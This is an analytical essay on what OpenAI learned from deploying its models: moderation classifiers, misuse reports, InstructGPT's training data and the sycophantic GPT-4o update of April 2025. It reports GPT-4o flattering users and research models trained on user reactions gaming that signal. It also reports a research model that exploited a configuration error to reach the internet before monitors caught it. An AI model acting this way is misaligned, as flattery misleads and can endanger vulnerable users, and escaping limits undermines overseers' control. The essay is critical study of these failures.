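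These results reasonably support deployment on some scale. At a rate of 0.04%, a developer has to search about 2.5 million prompts to find 1,000 that involve self-harm, and a pilot with a few customers may not produce that many. Some categories were still too rare in real traffic, so the team had a model write new examples based on the real ones. Traffic also depends on who the customers are. Only about 5% of the training samples were in languages other than English, and OpenAI had not rigorously tested the classifier on those languages. Internal red teaming revealed some faults, such as high hate scores for harmless text containing a hash sign.

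This evidence is all about detection, and the paper does not report whether misuse fell once OpenAI was using the classifier. Outsiders cannot repeat the main test because OpenAI withheld the production data for privacy and legal reasons.

### The figures OpenAI has published

In March 2022 Miles Brundage and his co-authors wrote that OpenAI was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year. The moderation paper provided a small part of this information in August, since its random samples give a rate for each kind of unwanted text. However, it counted only texts, so it didn't show how many people were responsible for them or what OpenAI had done in response.

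OpenAI's regular reports on misuse came later. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) says that OpenAI began publishing its threat reports two years earlier, which puts the start in early 2024. *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) reports that OpenAI disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks between January and October of that year. This count is not comparable with the "hundreds of actors" in the 2022 post, because one operation may involve many accounts and the 2022 figure covered every kind of misuse.

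The reports are mostly case studies, and some show what a host can find out. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes an investigation that began with social media posts written by ChatGPT. It led to a supposed think tank in Israel, a website with copied and misattributed academic work, and an index of national "sovereignty" that rated Russia favorably. OpenAI banned the accounts and judged that the campaign had reached fairly small audiences. The company has evidently become better at finding influence operations, but a collection of successes cannot show what share of operations it finds.

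Its figures on violence have the same weakness. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that it gave no figure for an earlier quarter, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no number of arrests. In one case that OpenAI linked to, Brazilian police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son. The farmer's lawyer denies his client's guilt and objects that OpenAI supplied only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators face the question of how much the model contributed, which AI Dungeon's players raised in 2021.

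Adler had made a similar complaint a year earlier, when OpenAI published figures on signs of suicidal thinking and psychosis among ChatGPT users. He wrote that readers could not tell whether anything had improved without historical comparisons, and he proposed regular reports like those of YouTube, Meta and Reddit. OpenAI has now promised a Community Safety Report every six months. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the first is due in early 2027, almost five years after the company said it was exploring whether to share incident statistics. The 2022 plan has so far produced many published cases and a few totals, but no series of figures that would let an outsider judge whether monitoring reduces misuse.

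OpenAI has also released a comparison for a new classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. In early tests with partner companies, it flagged 48% fewer images than the system it was compared with while catching the same number of abusive ones, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026). That nearly doubles precision, which saves human reviewers a lot of work. Recall did not change, and the comparison doesn't show how many abusive images both systems missed. ChatGPT now also warns users who ask for material that sexualises children and suspends their accounts for 24 hours. Repeat offenders can lose their accounts permanently.

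### Misuse that a host does not see

A classifier detects the categories its makers have defined. The eight scores in the moderation paper do not cover spam for dubious medicines, political manipulation or malware, so OpenAI could not have relied on the classifier to find the misuse it had most feared in 2020, or the medical spam that surprised it. Staff have to discover a new kind of misuse some other way before they can write a definition and collect examples. They may notice odd patterns in an account, read a news story or, as perhaps happened with AI Dungeon, hear from a customer.

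Privacy limits how much anyone can read. OpenAI masked personal details in the moderation data, but human labellers still read the texts. In August 2026 it introduced Private Safety Processing, which is meant to detect misuse without exposing customers' sensitive conversations (The American Bazaar, *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data*, 2026). If such systems work, they ease the conflict between monitoring and privacy that drove AI Dungeon's players to revolt. But they may also make it harder to find problems that no one has defined, because those are the problems that most require a person to read the conversation.

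OpenAI's monitoring has expanded since 2022 but remains incomplete. In November 2026, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described monitoring models across most internal and external uses. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* adds that this includes every internal use in which a model has tools, and that the company can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. No customer was using that model. OpenAI could watch and stop it because it ran on OpenAI's computers, an advantage that a developer has before release as well as after.

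Users who want to avoid scrutiny can also use other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that had returned after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other companies' video models. OpenAI could see the prompts but not the videos. OpenAI can share what it knows with other hosts, but nobody can monitor an open-weight model that an attacker runs privately.

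An attacker might also buy access to a commercial model from an illicit reseller. The traffic still passes through the host's computers, but the host may not be able to tell who is sending it. If the host suspends the reseller's account, the attacker can buy access from another reseller.

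## Whether deployment improved training on human feedback

Deployment can supply RLHF with users' questions, which show a developer what to train a model for. It can also supply ratings, such as a thumbs-up, which show which answers people liked, and reports of particular mistakes, such as a false answer, which somebody can check. OpenAI has used all three, and the evidence that they helped is strongest for the questions.

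### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst, and a smaller model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings.
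3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model learns from pairs of answers. If a contractor preferred answer A to answer B, training reduces the quantity

−log σ(r(A) − r(B))

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts the difference into a probability. Equal scores mean that A has a 50% chance of being the preferred answer, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. In the last step, training maximises

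r(answer) − β log(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new is the probability the model in training assigns to the answer, p_old is the probability the model from step 1 assigned to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model from drifting towards strange answers that the reward model scores too highly.

Deployment supplied most of the prompts for InstructGPT, which came from customers trying early versions of it in the Playground, a web page for using OpenAI's models directly. OpenAI used no data from customers' live products. The answers and rankings came from about 40 contractors hired through Upwork and Scale AI. They could not see why a customer had asked something, so they had to guess what the customer wanted.

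At first OpenAI could not get prompts suitable for training from its customers, because they seldom gave GPT-3 plain instructions. Contractors wrote the prompts for the first InstructGPT models instead, basing some on the uses people had described when they applied for API access. Customers began to supply suitable prompts once they had a model that could follow instructions. This is a decent argument for releasing models in steps, since what people ask depends on what they think the current model can do.

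Training didn't require prompts from many people, though, because OpenAI kept up to 200 from each user. In principle, 155 users could have supplied all 31,000 prompts for the last step. For most of the project, OpenAI also chose its API users from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which biased the group towards their networks.

### What customers' questions added

The team tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data it had kept out of training. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when the team gave GPT-3 a carefully chosen set of examples to imitate. In tasks such as summarising, where a model should use only the text it is given, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

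The safety results were more mixed. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. RLHF had made the model better at doing what people asked, so it was safer mainly when they asked for something safe. InstructGPT showed no significant improvement on two tests of bias.

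These results compare a model trained on human feedback with one that was not, so they don't show what customers contributed. A comparison with two public datasets, FLAN and T0, comes closer to showing that. Both consist of standard language tasks rewritten as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each. Contractors compared the answers of these two models and InstructGPT with those of a baseline, the 175-billion-parameter model from step 1. They preferred InstructGPT's answers to the baseline's 73.4% of the time, the FLAN model's 29.8% and the T0 model's 26.8%.

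The team thought the public datasets contained the wrong tasks. The datasets favour tasks that a computer can mark, such as classifying text and answering questions, but these made up only about 18% of what customers wanted. Writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The team also thought the datasets lacked the variety of real requests.

However, the models differed in more than their prompts. InstructGPT was trained on contractors' demonstrations and rankings, and with reinforcement learning, while the FLAN and T0 models used none of these. The test prompts came from the same source as InstructGPT's training prompts, and the judges came from the team that had produced its training data. The baseline, like the FLAN and T0 models, had learned only by imitation, from about 13,000 prompts. Contractors still preferred it about 70% of the time to those models, which were trained on a million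 public examples. Reinforcement learning therefore can't explain the whole gap, but the quality of the contractors' demonstrations might explain much of the rest.

A cleaner experiment would run all three steps twice, once with customers' prompts and once with the same number of prompts invented by contractors, and test both models on new customers. Ouyang and colleagues did not report such an experiment. Their results make it likely that realistic prompts helped a good deal, but contractors with a good description of the customers might have been able to write similar ones.

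### GPT-4 and the flagged answers

In its April 2023 post, OpenAI said GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content and 40% more likely to produce factual content. It credited the gain in accuracy partly to ChatGPT answers that users flagged as incorrect. Both figures come from internal evaluations, according to OpenAI's product page for GPT-4.

The 82% figure refers to a difficult set of prompts meant to draw out unsafe answers. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* explains how the company trained the model to refuse them. GPT-4 itself graded answers against OpenAI's written rules, so that refusing to help with a crime earned a reward and refusing a harmless request did not. Users did not judge the answers, but they again supplied prompts. Most of the prompts came from production traffic, with users' consent, and OpenAI sorted them with tools including its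 moderation classifier. Red teamers and language models wrote others.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 for factual accuracy on nine internal sets of adversarial questions. If the 40% in the post is the same gain expressed as a relative increase, GPT-3.5 was right a little less than half the time and GPT-4 about two-thirds of the time.

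OpenAI handled two types of factual error differently. To reduce false claims about the world, it collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged, gathered further comparisons from labellers, and used them to train its reward models. To reduce inventions in tasks such as summarising, it used synthetic data instead of user reports. GPT-4 listed the inventions in its own answer and rewrote the answer without them, up to five times if necessary, and OpenAI trained on the original and corrected answers as a pair. GPT-4 scored 19 points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding the first type of error and 29 points higher at avoiding the second. The larger gain therefore came where OpenAI had relied on synthetic data, though the second type may simply be easier to fix, and GPT-4 was a more capable model in any case.

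OpenAI also used flagged answers to build a test for false claims about the world. If the 19-point gain comes from that test, it probably overstates the improvement, because the test would include many questions that an earlier ChatGPT model had got wrong.

The technical report contains evidence that RLHF as a whole made GPT-4 more truthful. On TruthfulQA, a public test of common misconceptions, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 before RLHF and much better afterwards. However, OpenAI had not checked whether the RLHF data contained questions from the test. The flags can account for only part of that improvement. GPT-4 finished its main training in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released, so flagged answers could affect only the later stages.

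Isolating the effect of the flagged answers would have required comparing versions of GPT-4 trained with and without them. OpenAI published no such comparison, and it withheld the details of its data and training methods for competitive and safety reasons. The flagged answers may well have been a main source of data, but nobody outside the company can tell how much they improved the model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

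Training on user ratings caused more trouble. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once and that this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

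Some invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose the total reward is the primary score plus w times the thumbs score, where w is the weight on users' ratings.

| Answer | Primary score | Thumbs score | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.13 |

The candid answer scores higher when the weight w is below 0.6, the two tie at 0.6, and the flattering answer scores higher above that. A small change in the weight is enough to reverse what the model learns, even if nobody decides to reward flattery. OpenAI has not published the weights it used.

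The company's standard tests looked good before release, and so did its A/B tests, in which it gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH felt off, and according to three employees it set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's own, milder account says that some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to its testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call".

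OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and it told one user who jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's release process did not include a test for sycophancy, although the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it and the GPT-4 system card had named the problem in 2023. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. In the essay that DT Next reprinted, Steven Adler claimed that a developer could check for sycophancy with less than $10 of computing power. Under his username, sjadler (2025), he had asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* what a test would have shown if OpenAI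 had run one. A test might have changed nothing, since OpenAI released the model despite a warning from its testers, but a bad score would have been harder to dismiss than the testers' impressions.

OpenAI concluded that problems of behaviour and personality should be able to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes offer new versions to volunteers first. It also repeated its 2023 argument and added that real use helps it spot subtle problems such as changes in tone. One of its biggest lessons was how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had seen less of a year earlier. It could hardly have learned this about its users in a laboratory.

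Ryan Lowe, who had co-led the InstructGPT team and had since left OpenAI, welcomed the explanation but thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky, because people did not understand all the ways it could go wrong. He thought the update was the first time OpenAI had used such data as an additional reward. He may be right, but *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals as a normal part of how the company teaches its models. In that account, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not promise in either account to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward.

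### What happened when Meta rewarded popularity

OpenAI published no experiment that varied the weight on users' ratings, but Meta did. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when a user of the Meta AI chatbot would respond to a message with a heart emoji, which users did for about one message in a thousand. They then trained three versions of a language model, giving this prediction a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 while keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3.

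In a live test, the version with a weight of 0.1 on hearts received 9.7% more hearts than the version with none, and the version with 0.3 received 28% more. However, helpfulness scores fell further as the weight rose, and safety scores fell for both. With too much weight on hearts, a model could learn to end its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". The reward model also sometimes penalised proper refusals, because users rarely send a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request.

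Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot that the team had not trained to get hearts, the same reward model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. So users' reactions can help a developer predict how people will receive a model, even if they are a poor training signal.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), also from Meta, reaches a similar conclusion. Its team found models of users' reactions unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. People tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, and to skip it when the chatbot asked a useful clarifying question. After a failed experiment, the team used these models only as additional scores for ranking candidate answers. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several kinds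 of user behaviour over different periods, instead of a single reaction, so that a developer can see which one the model is exploiting and train against it.

### Whether use exposed the fault or caused it

OpenAI can fairly say that public use exposed in a weekend what its tests had missed, and that it could withdraw the update because it ran the model itself. But the A/B test was also real use, at the small scale where OpenAI says it prefers to learn, and its results wrongly favored the update. Running the test on more people would only have made the company more confident in the wrong answer. Users' written complaints revealed the problem after their clicks had favored the update.

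The evidence that ratings helped cause the fault is good but incomplete. OpenAI wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Meta's experiment makes this explanation more believable. But OpenAI did not release a version of the update retrained without the thumbs reward, so outsiders cannot measure how much harm users' ratings did, just as they cannot measure how much the flags helped GPT-4.

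Public use also took longer to expose the problem than the quick reversal suggests. The version OpenAI restored dated from late March and was among the last couple of updates that Altman admitted had been too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the one before. Since March, Altman and other leaders had been receiving strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, and were not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

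Hill and Valentino-DeVries report nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases are not all due to the April update, and a crisis during a conversation doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it. But they are hard to reconcile with the assumption that failures will be mild enough to learn from. The danger was also not new to OpenAI. Gretchen Krueger, who signed the 2022 post, said the harm was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020 she had worried about vulnerable people using Replika, a companion app built on OpenAI's technology.

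Some users never considered GPT-4o's manner a fault. They protested when OpenAI prepared to retire the model in February 2026, partly because they found its successor cold. Fortune (2026) reported that about 100,000 people still used GPT-4o every day.
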